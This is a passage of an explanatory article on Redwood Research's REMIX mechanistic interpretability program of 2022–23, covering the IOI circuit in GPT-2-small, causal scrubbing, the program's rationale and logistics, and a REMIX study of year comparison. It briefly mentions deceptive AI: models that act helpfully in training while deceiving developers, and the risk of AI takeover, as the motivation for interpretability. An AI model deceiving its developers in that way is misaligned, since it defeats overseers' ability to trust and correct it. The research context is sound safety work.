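# REMIX, Redwood Research's mechanistic interpretability program of winter 2022–23: its announcement, design and application process

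## What was REMIX, and what research did it ask people to do?

REMIX, short for the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was a paid research program that Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organization, ran in Berkeley, California, in the winter of 2022–23. It focused on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by working out the computations inside it. Redwood Research announced the program in late October 2022. It planned to bring in 30 to 50 people for at least a month each, mostly in December or January. Participants would do original research on how small language models perform particular tasks and test their explanations with a method called causal scrubbing. Applicants did not need any experience in interpretability. Redwood Research describes REMIX on its website as a month-long program that first ran that winter.

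### Redwood in autumn 2022

Redwood started in 2021. Its first big project was on adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train the model on them. The aim was a system that would never produce text in which someone gets injured, but in September 2022 Redwood's staff wrote that they had fallen well short of that goal.

By then Redwood Research had also moved into interpretability. When it advertised a training course in spring 2022, it said it had spent a lot of time since January researching the internals of language models, and that the new course would probably cover interpretability more systematically as a result.

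That course was the second run of MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. MLAB took people who could already program well and had them build machine learning systems from scratch, in pairs, for about eight hours a day. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, planned the first run for January 3 to 22, 2022, and expected to invite about 20 people. Sources disagree about how many came. Redwood's advertisement for the second run gives 28 participants, while Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research* page gives 40 and dates the course to December 2021. The organizers' own number is the better one, and Redwood Research also dates the first run to January 2022 on its website. (Forty is roughly the number of places Redwood planned for the second run, so the wiki may have mixed the two up.)

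MLAB's second run took place in August 2022. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* gave the planned dates as August 15 to September 2. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend future MLABs to a friend or colleague at an average of 9.2 out of 10. Redwood quoted that score in the REMIX announcement because REMIX's first week would follow the MLAB format. The score is good evidence that people liked the teaching, but much weaker evidence about the rest of REMIX, where participants would have no prepared exercises and nobody would know the answers in advance.

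### Indirect object identification

Redwood expected most participants to study GPT-2-small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Like nearly all modern language models, it is a transformer. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 12 layers reads these numbers and adds to them.

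The most important components here are the attention heads, 12 in each layer and 144 in all. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At a given token, it assigns a weight to each position so far, reads mostly from those with the highest weights (it "attends" to them), and adds information about them to the current token's stream. A circuit is a set of a model's components that together carry out a particular behavior.

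Redwood's showpiece was a circuit for a behavior it called indirect object identification (IOI). In the announcement's example, GPT-2-small correctly predicts that "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" continues with "Bob" rather than "Alice". A simple way to get the right answer is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, argued that GPT-2-small runs something close to this recipe, and they identified 26 attention heads mainly responsible for it. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the other name. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind.

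To find the heads, they worked backward from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head sent to a chosen destination with what it would have sent on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the lead shrank, the head had been sending useful information to that destination. They then looked for earlier heads that fed the ones they had just found, and repeated this back toward the input.

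In the apple sentence, the circuit works roughly like this:

1. At the second "Alice", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "Alice" and record where it stands.
2. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, Alice) pick up that record and steer later heads away from both occurrences of "Alice".
3. Also at "to", *name mover heads* attend to the name that is left, "Bob", and copy it to the output.

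The evidence for the third step is especially direct. Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The duplicate token heads mostly pass on the *position* of the first "Alice" (a pointer, in programming terms), not the name itself. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the early heads' output with their output from other sentences. The damage was at least 88% as large as from disrupting the S-inhibition heads themselves when the repeated name stood in a different place, but under 8% as large when the names were different and stood in the same places.

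Some of that position information comes from induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had described in 2021. If a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. It relies on an earlier head, called a previous token head, to mark "B" as the token that followed "A". At the second "Alice", an induction head therefore attends to "went", the word after the first "Alice". This would usually make the model more likely to predict "went", but later heads in the IOI circuit use the induction head's output as a sign of where "Alice" appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the circuit converts that output into position information.

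To check that they had not missed any copies of the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers they had found at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The model's lead for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally move the name to the output had started doing so. The team identified the eight most influential of these as "backup name mover heads". They guessed that dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random, had made the model robust to damage. The REMIX announcement describes the experiment as removing the influence of the circuit primarily responsible for IOI, but it removed only the name movers, not all 26 heads in the circuit.

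How complete was the explanation? When Wang and colleagues knocked out the attention heads outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its lead. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst cases opened a gap nearly as large as the original lead. So the 26 heads really are involved, and there is more going on that the account leaves out. (It also leaves out the MLP layers, the transformer's other main component. With all of those after the first one knocked out, the model could not do the task at all.)

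The circuit did suggest a way to fool the model. If GPT-2-small relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating *both* names should confuse it. When a sentence like "Bob had a good day", which repeats the recipient's name, was added to the middle of the story, the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of the giver did not have this effect. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

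IOI has since become a standard example in the field. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it as a test case, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that outlines the circuit correctly but misattributes the work to Anthropic.

### Testing an explanation with causal scrubbing

The IOI team had to devise its own checks, as was normal at the time. Anyone evaluating a result had to understand both the explanation and the behavior in depth, then use their judgment. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a standard test that follows mechanically from the explanation. In an early draft of that work, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues invited readers who wanted to try the method in person to apply to REMIX.

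Suppose a researcher claims that some value inside a model carries only one piece of information. The researcher should then be able to replace that value with the one the model computes on any other input that shares that information, without hurting performance. If performance drops, the claim was wrong or incomplete.

The first step is to state the hypothesis precisely. The researcher draws a graph of the model's computation and a simpler graph of what the model is supposedly doing, then says which parts of the first correspond to parts of the second. Any part of the first graph without a counterpart counts as unimportant.

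Redwood's worked example is a toy model that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D reports whether either check is true. Component C and the third number do not matter.

**Step two is to make every swap that the hypothesis allows.** In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times, so A's value on one input can replace its value on the other. D's values can also be swapped, because at least one check is true for each input. B's values can't be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C can take its value from any input.

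The algorithm starts at the output and works back. For each important component, it randomly picks an input that agrees with the original on the relevant feature. It then repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into that component, with a fresh choice each time. Unimportant components get their values from random inputs. A single run can therefore combine pieces of many inputs, up to 51 in one of Redwood's own tests.

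On the apple sentence, a researcher might hypothesize that a certain head outputs only the position of the repeated name. They could then replace the head's output with its output on "Tom and Emma drove to the beach and Emma handed a towel to", where the repeated name also comes second, but not with its output on a version that begins "Emma and Tom". Wang and colleagues had made similar swaps by hand for the links that interested them. Causal scrubbing makes all such swaps at once, including ones the researcher would not have thought to try.

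Redwood replaced a component's output with its value from another input. Researchers more often set the output to zero, or to its average, as the IOI team did. Redwood objected that this can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a change in performance may reflect the strange state and not the loss of information. A value from another real input resembles what the component usually produces but has no connection to the current sentence.

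**Step three is to compare performance before and after.** The usual measure is loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts. Redwood put the result on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched model and 0% is the loss after someone shuffles the correct answers, so that they no longer match the model's predictions:

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss) × 100%

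In a hypothetical example, a model has a loss of 0.5 on a task, 4.5 once the answers are shuffled, and 1.5 with the swaps in place. The share recovered is (4.5 − 1.5) ÷ (4.5 − 0.5), or 75%.

There is no agreed answer on whether 75% is good. The score can fall below zero or go above 100%, and it is not literally the fraction of the behavior that someone has explained. A few months after the method came out, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors and Redwood's chief technology officer, wrote of such scores, "I don’t really know what those numbers mean."

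Redwood acknowledged in the announcement that causal scrubbing can reject hypotheses but cannot confirm them. A false or incomplete explanation can still get a high score in several ways.

One is that the test data may not distinguish between two explanations. Suppose the repeated name came second in every test sentence. Then "this head outputs the position of the repeated name" and "this head outputs the position of the second name" would allow the same swaps and get the same score, though at most one is right.

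Another problem is vagueness. If a hypothesis treats the whole model as a single box that computes the right answer, it allows no swaps that could hurt performance, so it scores perfectly but explains nothing. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* discusses how overly vague hypotheses can pass the test.

Errors in an explanation can also cancel out. In GPT-2-small, a few "negative name mover heads" make the right name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. If an explanation ignores these heads, testing it scrambles them, which improves performance and makes the remaining heads look more important than they are. That gain can hide the loss from something else the explanation is missing.

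As a remedy, Redwood proposed letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever it would change the score the most, which should expose anything important the original had left out. But Redwood did not expect any test to be conclusive. It saw an explanation of a network as an argument that a later argument could overturn, unlike a mathematical proof.

### The research cycle

For participants, all this came down to a loop: explore, form a hypothesis, test it, refine it.

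Participants could use any technique to explore a model. Neural networks are convenient to explore because a researcher can rerun a model with one feature of the input changed and everything else exactly the same, and can read nearly any internal value. For the tests, though, Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing in all serious research that participants submitted to its internal review.

According to a Redwood researcher quoted in the announcement, it is fairly easy to come up with a hunch about what some part of the model is doing, and the hard part is usually testing it. The hunch is often partly right, and a careless test may lead people to reject it too early. The researcher describes a typical result as "I was kind of right but also kind of wrong", after which the cycle of guessing and testing starts over.

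Redwood's own study of induction heads illustrates a few rounds of this loop. The team took a two-layer attention-only model and began with the standard explanation that an induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. Under causal scrubbing, that hypothesis recovered only 35% of performance. The team then loosened it by letting the head match on three consecutive tokens instead of one, letting more of the first layer's output at the current position reach the head, and separately treating three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. REMIX participants were to reproduce some of this work in their first week, then try the same approach on behaviors that nobody had explained.

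## Why did Redwood want dozens of newcomers to do this research at once?

By autumn 2022, researchers had explained very few interesting behaviors of language models, even in models far smaller than the best of the day. Redwood wanted many more explanations. It also hoped to train and hire people and to get some practice at running a large project, according to the program's announcement, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022).

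### What Redwood hoped to gain

Redwood knew a fair amount about how GPT-2-small does IOI, but not how much of that held for other models or tasks. With more behaviors explained, researchers could check whether different models do the same thing in the same way. They could also find out how good the existing techniques were and come up with new ones. More examples would also help Redwood build software to support this kind of research, or even automate it.

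Redwood was partly hoping for lucky discoveries. It thought each behavior studied brought some chance of finding something really interesting, as had happened with induction heads and with the pointers in the IOI circuit. More people studying more behaviors should therefore make more such discoveries.

Redwood's underlying worry was AI takeover. If two AI systems behaved equally helpfully throughout training, one of them because it was deceiving its developers, nobody could tell them apart by watching what they did. Redwood hoped that mature interpretability techniques could distinguish them by looking at their internals. Explaining how GPT-2-small picks a name is a long way from that, and Redwood linked the two indirectly, on the grounds that explaining behaviors gives researchers practical know-how and raises theoretical questions. Causal scrubbing had come out of such work.

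Redwood also said it might hire people who produced valuable research, and it expected the others to leave with skills they could use elsewhere. Finally, it thought a huge collaborative project on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) might be useful someday, and it wanted to practice for one.

### The argument for working in parallel

Different people can study different behaviors of the same model without waiting for each other. The field was also so small that Redwood thought newcomers could plausibly make important discoveries. Redwood said a big obstacle had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence, without which it expected a large group's results to be pretty unreliable. It argued that causal scrubbing, its recent case studies and its software library had changed this.

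Redwood expected causal scrubbing to make reviewing everyone's research much more efficient, even though it can only reject explanations. It is unclear whether that is enough when most of the researchers are new.

As a filter, the test probably saves a lot of work. Suppose 12 groups each test an explanation and five get poor scores. Those five groups can tell that something is wrong without anyone studying the behaviors in depth, and they can keep working before a reviewer spends any time on them. The other seven still need review, because a vague hypothesis or a badly chosen set of test sentences can also produce a high score, and a reviewer has to understand the explanation to notice. Beginners seem more likely to make these mistakes.

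Having many groups makes this worse. A group that keeps revising its hypothesis until the score goes up will sometimes raise it for the wrong reason, and a dozen groups will do so more often than one. Testing the final version on fresh sentences would catch some of these cases but not all, so Redwood's internal review still needed people who could judge an explanation on its merits. Redwood also wanted participants to critique each other's findings.

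Causal scrubbing turned out to be a strict filter. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris looks back on this period with Ryan Greenblatt, who was one of Redwood's interpretability researchers. Shlegeris recalls that when Redwood applied causal scrubbing to various explanations people had given over the years, the scores were "pretty unimpressive". Some low scores are expected from a test designed to reject explanations. But if experienced researchers' explanations also scored poorly, a beginner with a low score could not tell whether they had made a basic mistake or had done about as well as anyone else.

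The case studies are weaker support. Besides IOI and induction heads, Redwood had studied a small transformer trained to tell whether brackets balance, as in "(())" but not "(()". Redwood said the work on induction heads and brackets had gone pretty straightforwardly. These studies showed that Redwood's own researchers could apply the methodology, but did not show that newcomers could do the same within a month. Redwood acknowledged that the IOI study was much less comprehensive than earlier work on how an image model detects curves. In the bracket study, anyone can write down a rule for balanced brackets before examining the model, which makes it much easier to guess what the model might be doing.

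Redwood Research said that its software library let people quickly specify experiments that would be "quite error-prone and painful with other tools". That should mean more experiments and fewer bugs, but also more results to review. The library does little to help a reviewer decide whether an explanation is right.

### Streetlight interpretability

Nadeau and colleagues included several of Shlegeris's doubts in the same post. His main concern was that Redwood had chosen behaviors because it expected them to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

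Shlegeris suspected that IOI and acronym completion, where a model follows a simple algorithm, were exceptions. He guessed that models mostly predict text well by using "huge piles of correlations and heuristics". In those cases it was not obvious how to apply any existing technique, or even how to state the goal. If a model adds up a thousand weak clues, a complete list of them is too long for a person to take in, and a short summary leaves most of them out.

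Choosing behaviors that looked easy to explain limited what REMIX could have found, however well it went. One of the large questions Redwood listed as still mostly unexplored was how far models use modular algorithms that humans can understand. Thirty more explanations of easy-looking behaviors would provide little evidence about that, because the researchers would have set aside the difficult cases before they started. The explanations could still show whether different models handle the *same* easy behavior in similar ways, which was one of Redwood's stated aims.

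### "Is" versus "was"

Redwood had made one serious attempt to study a behavior that wasn't chosen for being easy to interpret. Greenblatt studied how small language models predict whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". Shlegeris describes this as a more or less randomly chosen big effect, meaning one that accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss.

Choosing between "is" and "was" is a very different kind of task from IOI, where a short rule gives the right answer. Either word could follow "The bakery on Mill Street", but a date earlier in the paragraph, the tense of the previous verb, or the word "former" before "bakery" would each shift the odds. Training favors any clue that improves the prediction even a little, so a model may learn a great many of them.

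Greenblatt worked with models of two to four layers. The idea was to rewrite the model so that its preference became a sum, roughly like this:

preference for "is" over "was" = effects of single words + effects of pairs of words + effects of triples + …

The first-order terms describe how each word affects the prediction individually. The second-order terms adjust that total for how words act in combination, and higher-order terms continue the pattern. Greenblatt then tried to work out what each term did and which ones he could simplify or set to zero. He read a lot of web text and looked at many plots of the higher-order terms. He got furthest with custom "polynomial" language models, whose design made the sum easier to compute.

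Greenblatt found what he called "a huge mess". The model might attend slightly more to a word because it was capitalized, and something else would then subtract part of that effect. The contributions of single words added up, a second-order term took away some of the total, a third-order term changed it again, and the MLP layers did further computation that he could not neatly describe. He could start listing these heuristics but saw no easy way to write them all down. He also saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another machine learning model, which he would then have to explain as well.

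The calculations also came to need a lot of computing power, because the number of word combinations grows quickly. A 20-word passage contains 190 pairs of words and 15,504 sets of five. Greenblatt recalls that the fifth-order terms were very hard to compute efficiently, and that the team put a lot of effort into infrastructure for this.

When Redwood announced REMIX, Shlegeris called the work preliminary. He wrote that the choice seemed to rely on a huge number of small effects, and guessed that this was more typical of language models than IOI was.

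Redwood never published the study, so the details come from Greenblatt's memory, and he says he cannot remember all the heuristics. The models were much smaller than GPT-2-small. He thinks bigger models mostly do not make the situation better, though they do in some ways, so the results may not fully transfer to them. He was also unsure whether he had broken the models down at the right level of abstraction, so some of the mess may come from the method. Studying one behavior cannot establish what is typical, but it gives better evidence about typical behaviors than studying several that researchers chose because they looked easy.

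Greenblatt drew a lesson that matters for every REMIX project. A component can affect a model's behavior and still be only one of many mechanisms behind it, perhaps not even the most important. A researcher who changes a component and sees the behavior change may therefore be wrong to conclude that this is how the model does it. Greenblatt thought that people often ignored how much of the effect their mechanism accounted for.

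Redwood's insistence on causal scrubbing looks like a good decision here. The score is hard to interpret, but researchers who use it have to consider how much their explanation leaves out. But a partial explanation is a serious problem for the larger hope of catching a deceptive system, because the deception could be in the unexplained part.

Researchers have not solved this since. Shlegeris says he does not think people have really tried the "is" versus "was" approach again, of taking some big part of a model's behavior and just trying to understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, says the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before making satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

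One difficulty is deciding what the parts of a network are. The IOI explanation is about attention heads, but Sharkey and colleagues report that a single head, like a single neuron, can respond to several different kinds of things. Some of a model's representations may also stretch across layers. Greenblatt mentions a more pessimistic idea, which Shlegeris had suggested long before, that a transformer may have no natural units above its basic mathematical operations, as biology has proteins and cells. In that case, any simpler description would lose a lot.

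Even a clean algorithm can be hard to recognize. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) with a method based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

### Why go ahead anyway?

Despite his doubts, Shlegeris thought streetlight interpretability still looked "pretty good". Redwood was also working on methods that might handle the harder behaviors, and he thought this work was plausibly the best research direction. Streetlight work had the advantage that he strongly suspected it could succeed.

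Shlegeris had kept finding new examples useful, though he thought they might become less so after about ten more projects. REMIX alone could have reached that number, since 30 to 50 participants in groups of three or four would make roughly 8 to 16 groups. If his guess was right and each group explained one behavior, the last few explanations might have been worth noticeably less than the first.

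Shlegeris estimated that the expected value of the research would cover the program's cost in money, and probably the organizers' time as well. He did not entirely trust that estimate. He wrote that running such a program was "a pretty weird thing to do" and that it would be somewhat odd for a large group to make progress this way. So Redwood ran the program partly to train people and get experience with large projects. The number of participants mattered much more for those purposes. Ten good researchers might have produced most of the useful examples, but Redwood could not have learned how to run a project with 50 people by working with ten.

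Two commenters on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI alignment research, were enthusiastic. One thought the problems and methods were solid enough to give participants a reasonable chance of meaningful progress within a month. This commenter thought the field was still far from being able to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, but could imagine large teams studying the most advanced models closely enough to notice it well in advance. The other wanted more efforts this ambitious and expected to learn a lot from REMIX even if it struggled.

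## Who could apply, how were they chosen, and how was the program organized?

Max Nadeau, Xander Davies, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, published the call for applications on October 27, 2022. They first set a deadline of November 8, which gave people less than two weeks, and later extended it to Sunday, November 13. (Nadeau and colleagues changed the date at the top of the announcement but left the old one at the bottom.)

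Redwood posted the call on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It also placed a short notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calling REMIX "a large collaborative research sprint". According to the notice, applicants did not need experience in interpretability, but it would help with advanced research.

### What applicants needed

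Redwood wanted people who were comfortable with basic Python, linear algebra, and at least one of PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy, which are software libraries for calculating with large arrays of numbers. REMIX would use PyTorch.

Participants would need these skills constantly. In GPT-2-small, the residual stream at each token is a list of 768 numbers, and attention heads multiply such lists by matrices. To check whether a head copies names, as the IOI team did, a researcher multiplies a name's list by the head's matrices and sees which words the result makes more likely. Someone who had to look up each of these steps would not have time to test many hypotheses in a month.

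Participants could choose how far to go into the harder mathematics. Redwood said one of its techniques was closely related to Wick products and Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organize calculations with many interacting terms.

Applicants did not need to know how a transformer works. Those who didn't would get preparatory materials from Redwood and have to build one before they came. Applicants also did not have to be interested in effective altruism, or sure that they wanted to work on AI alignment in the long term.

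Redwood was especially interested in people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics, biology or physics. Among people who could program and knew the mathematics, it mainly looked for "rigorous curiosity", meaning a drive to explore all the ways a model might be doing something, then narrow them down with careful experiments.

This seems like the right thing to look for. A good programmer can run a test more easily but won't necessarily know which test to run. Someone used to experiments is more likely to notice when their test sentences can't distinguish between two explanations.

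The call may not have reached many such people. Most readers of the two forums already had some interest in AI safety or effective altruism, so an economist with no connection to either would probably not have heard of REMIX.

### Selection

Applicants would fill out a form, take programming tests from Triplebyte (a company that assessed software engineers for employers), and then interview with Redwood. The form asked many questions about availability and let applicants say whether they were interested in leading a team.

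A reader asked in the comments how much coding experience applicants needed compared with MLAB. The organizers replied that they expected about the same level of Python, plus familiarity with PyTorch, which they had not expected for MLAB. That is a bit stricter than the announcement, which accepted TensorFlow or NumPy instead. The difference makes sense because MLAB had about three weeks to teach people machine learning, while REMIX had only one week of training, which Redwood needed for interpretability.

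The organizers said the pass mark would vary somewhat with an applicant's other traits, such as their background in mathematics or empirical science. A good experimental physicist could presumably get in with weaker Python than someone who had only written software. The Triplebyte tests measured programming, so Redwood had to judge curiosity from the form and the interview, and interviewers can easily disagree about how curious someone is.

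### Dates, pay and visas

Participants had to come to Berkeley for at least a month, and Redwood preferred people who could stay longer. It expected most of them to come in December, January or both, though a few could start immediately.

The organizers had not settled the schedule when they published the call. When a reader asked whether someone free only in November should apply, they answered "Probably no." They said applicants would probably have to be available in January, and preferably earlier as well. Most people would probably form one big cohort in January. Earlier arrivals would come in groups, if possible, so they could do the training week together.

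At least one group seems to have started before January. In his podcast with Greenblatt, Shlegeris recalls that Redwood was running its interpretability bootcamp in "something like December 2022" and that the participants had a week's vacation.

Redwood would cover housing and travel and pay participants for their time. The announcement did not give an amount, but Redwood promised to explain the payment structure before asking anyone to commit. On November 5 a reader, Angelina Li, asked for an approximate range to pass on to a friend, but nobody answered her in the thread. People lost little by applying without knowing the figure, but anyone who would have to give up a month's salary could not tell until late in the process whether they could afford to take part.

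Foreign applicants would need the right to work in the United States to attend in person, because REMIX was a research sprint as well as a course and Redwood planned to pay stipends. Redwood could not guarantee that it would sponsor their visas. It was optimistic about foreign students at American universities, who could use Curricular Practical Training, which lets them work as part of their studies. It encouraged other foreign applicants to apply anyway and said it would consider them case by case. For exceptional candidates, it might sponsor a visa so that they could join later, or let them take part remotely for a while. Joining later would probably have meant missing the January cohort, which included most of the other participants.

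### Could people with ordinary jobs take part?

One commenter objected that their employer would not give them a couple of months off for something of no value to the company, and said they had never heard of a colleague taking a sabbatical. They had a junior software job on the East Coast, unrelated to AI, and spent much of their free time reading AI research and doing their own projects, so they were the kind of newcomer Redwood hoped to attract. They wrote that the logistics made such programs "pretty much impossible for a large class of people."

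Another commenter suggested asking the employer. They had worked at several software companies where this would have been no problem, and knew someone who took a year off to drive around Europe in a van. They acknowledged that this was anecdotal.

The reply is good advice for some people, but it does not answer the objection. Many employers won't agree, and a junior employee is in a poor position to insist. The commenter slightly overstated the requirement, since the minimum was one month, but that is still more vacation than most American employees get in a year. The short notice made things worse. Someone who applied on November 13 would have had about seven weeks until the start of January, and would have spent some of that time on tests and an interview before they could ask for leave.

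Students, academics and people between jobs would have found it much easier to attend for a month or more in winter. University vacations cover part of December and January, and a student can often rearrange a month of research. Redwood could have made attendance easier for others only by changing the program a good deal, for example by running it part-time or remotely, which would have made pair programming and close supervision harder. The timing and the one-month minimum probably affected who came as much as the programming tests did.

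### The first week

The first week would follow MLAB's format, with a prepared curriculum and participants programming in pairs. Shlegeris had based MLAB on his experience at App Academy, a coding bootcamp he attended at 19. Beginners often get stuck on small, annoying problems, and he found that people could work for many hours at a time if someone nearby could get them unstuck.

The approximate timetable was:

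- Monday: use Redwood's software to read the output of individual attention heads and to run experiments that change it.
- Tuesday: reproduce results about induction heads in a small language model.
- Wednesday: investigate the induction heads in the same model with causal scrubbing.
- Thursday: reproduce some of Redwood's causal scrubbing results on the model that classifies brackets as balanced or unbalanced.
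- Friday: reproduce some of the IOI results.

Redwood's software represents a model as a computational graph, which is a network of individual operations, and lets the user rewrite it. Transformer code usually combines the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer in a single step. To change one head in GPT-2-small, for example, a researcher can rewrite that step as a sum of 12 terms, one for each head, and then replace that head's term. Rewriting the step this way does not change the model's predictions; only replacing the term can.

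Monday's exercises also included virtual attention heads. If one head copies information from the third word to the seventh, and a head in a later layer copies it from the seventh to the tenth, together they act like a single head that copies from the third word to the tenth. A researcher who studied the heads only one at a time could miss this.

On Tuesday, participants would see the well-known behavior of induction heads for themselves, and on Wednesday they would test an explanation of it. Redwood's own first explanation had scored badly, so participants would learn early that a familiar and plausible explanation can get a poor score.

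For the bracket model, participants had to think about which strings would distinguish a model that only counts brackets from one that also checks their order. The string "())(", for example, has two opening and two closing brackets but is not balanced, because the second closing bracket comes too early. A model that only counted brackets would get this string wrong but many others right.

The IOI exercises came last, although they were the closest to the work most participants would be doing from the following Monday. Redwood planned to cover only some of the IOI results, presumably because one day is not much time for such a detailed study. It said it might hold more training days later, perhaps as optional weekend events.

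### Research in small groups

After that, participants would work in small groups. They would divide their time between investigating behaviors, explaining their findings to the other researchers, and reading and criticizing the others' findings. Someone who came for four weeks would have three weeks for this.

That is very short for original research, especially for a beginner, but short projects can be useful. Looking back at Redwood's first big project, on adversarial training, Shlegeris says he wishes the organization had started with a one-month project that produced something tangible. The team would have gone through the whole process once and learned from its mistakes without losing much time. REMIX gave newcomers roughly this kind of short first project.

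The program was too short for participants to spend a week looking for a topic. In reply to a reader's question, the organizers said that participants didn't need to bring research plans and would by default do research directed by Redwood staff.

This meant a lot of work for the staff. If one supervisor could look after three groups properly, Redwood would need up to six supervisors for groups of three or four, and up to nine if participants worked in pairs. The supervisors would also have their own research to do. Larger groups would need fewer supervisors, but each person would have less to do, and large groups can be awkward when the work is mostly writing code.

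Redwood planned to recruit team leaders from the applicants. They would arrive early, learn the tools and research directions, and then help new participants get started and give them research advice. Leaders would stay for about two months. Redwood also wanted some people to start as soon as possible to try out the training materials and help decide how to structure the program.

A leader who arrived in early December would have started about a month before the January cohort. That is enough time to learn to help with the software, which is probably what beginners need most often. Groups would still have needed experienced researchers for harder questions, such as whether to abandon a hypothesis or whether a behavior was worth studying.

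*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work as part of REMIX and ran the initial experiments together. Alexandre Variengien, then a Redwood intern who had worked on the IOI study, supervised the experiments and the writing. Redwood continued to provide computing power and travel support after the program, so promising projects could continue beyond the month in Berkeley.

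Shlegeris gave talks in the classroom. Chris MacLeod worked on curriculum development for both MLAB and REMIX, according to his staff page at the AI safety organization FAR.AI. He had previously worked on interviewing and assessment design at Triplebyte, the company whose tests Redwood used to select participants.

### Review, tools and shared records

The announcement quotes a Redwood researcher whose account suggests how strong groups' arguments might need to be in the internal review. The researcher enjoyed building a persuasive case from several experiments and from adversarial examples, inputs that should fool the model if the explanation is right. They often felt they had to convince "some sort of imaginary adversary (sometimes not imaginary!)", which made them careful to claim only what they could back up.

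Redwood expected to change its plans as it found out what was slowing people down. For instance, it might assign staff or contractors to maintain and improve the software full-time. With dozens of people using the same library, one bug could hold up several groups, and most participants would not know the code well enough to fix it.

Participants could also work on the tools if they were interested and Redwood thought it wouldn't be "too chaotic". Oliver Hayman did similar work during REMIX, on an early prototype of the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates part of the search for a circuit.

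Redwood also considered setting up a wiki where groups could record what they noticed about particular parts of a model. It compared the wiki to OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision models respond to.

A wiki could have saved groups a lot of work. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2-small (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) are in both the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found and the IOI circuit, where they act as induction heads. A group that came across one of them could have looked it up and started with a reasonable guess about what it did. The guess might be wrong, since a head can do different things in different sentences, but it would be quick to test.

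This kind of sharing works best if everyone studies the same model, and Redwood planned to focus mostly on one. A few participants might look at somewhat larger models, or at small transformers trained on tasks other than language. Focusing on one model made it easier to train people and combine their results, but it also meant that REMIX would produce less evidence on how different models compare.

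## What happened when the program ran?

At least two papers came out of REMIX, and within months Redwood moved away from the kind of research the program was for. There is little public information about the program itself, including how many people took part.

Redwood does not seem to have published the number of REMIX participants. The commonly repeated figure of 30 to 50 is what Redwood expected before it had chosen anyone. In spring 2023 an anonymous account, Omega, wrote in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that Redwood had temporarily brought in "30-50 junior staff" for REMIX, but this repeats the announcement's range, and an actual head count would probably have been more precise.

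Participants' accounts are scarce too. One wrote, on finishing the month, that "sometimes, life can just be an order of magnitude better", but did not say how the research went.

### How GPT-2-small compares years

The best-documented REMIX project is the study of sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 makes sense. Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns that can have a duration ("war", "dynasty", "pilgrimage") and a range of start years. They scored the model by adding up the probability it gave to valid years and subtracting the probability it gave to invalid ones:

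probability difference = P(years after the start year) − P(all other years)

A perfect model would score 100%, and one that always chose an invalid year would score −100%. GPT-2-small averaged 81.7%.

They used path patching to find the parts responsible. This technique, from the IOI team, replaces what one component sends to another with what it would have sent on a different sentence. The other sentence was identical except that its start year ended in 01. If a component normally favors years after 1732, feeding it 1701 makes it favor years after 1701, so the model starts giving probability to impossible answers like 1715.

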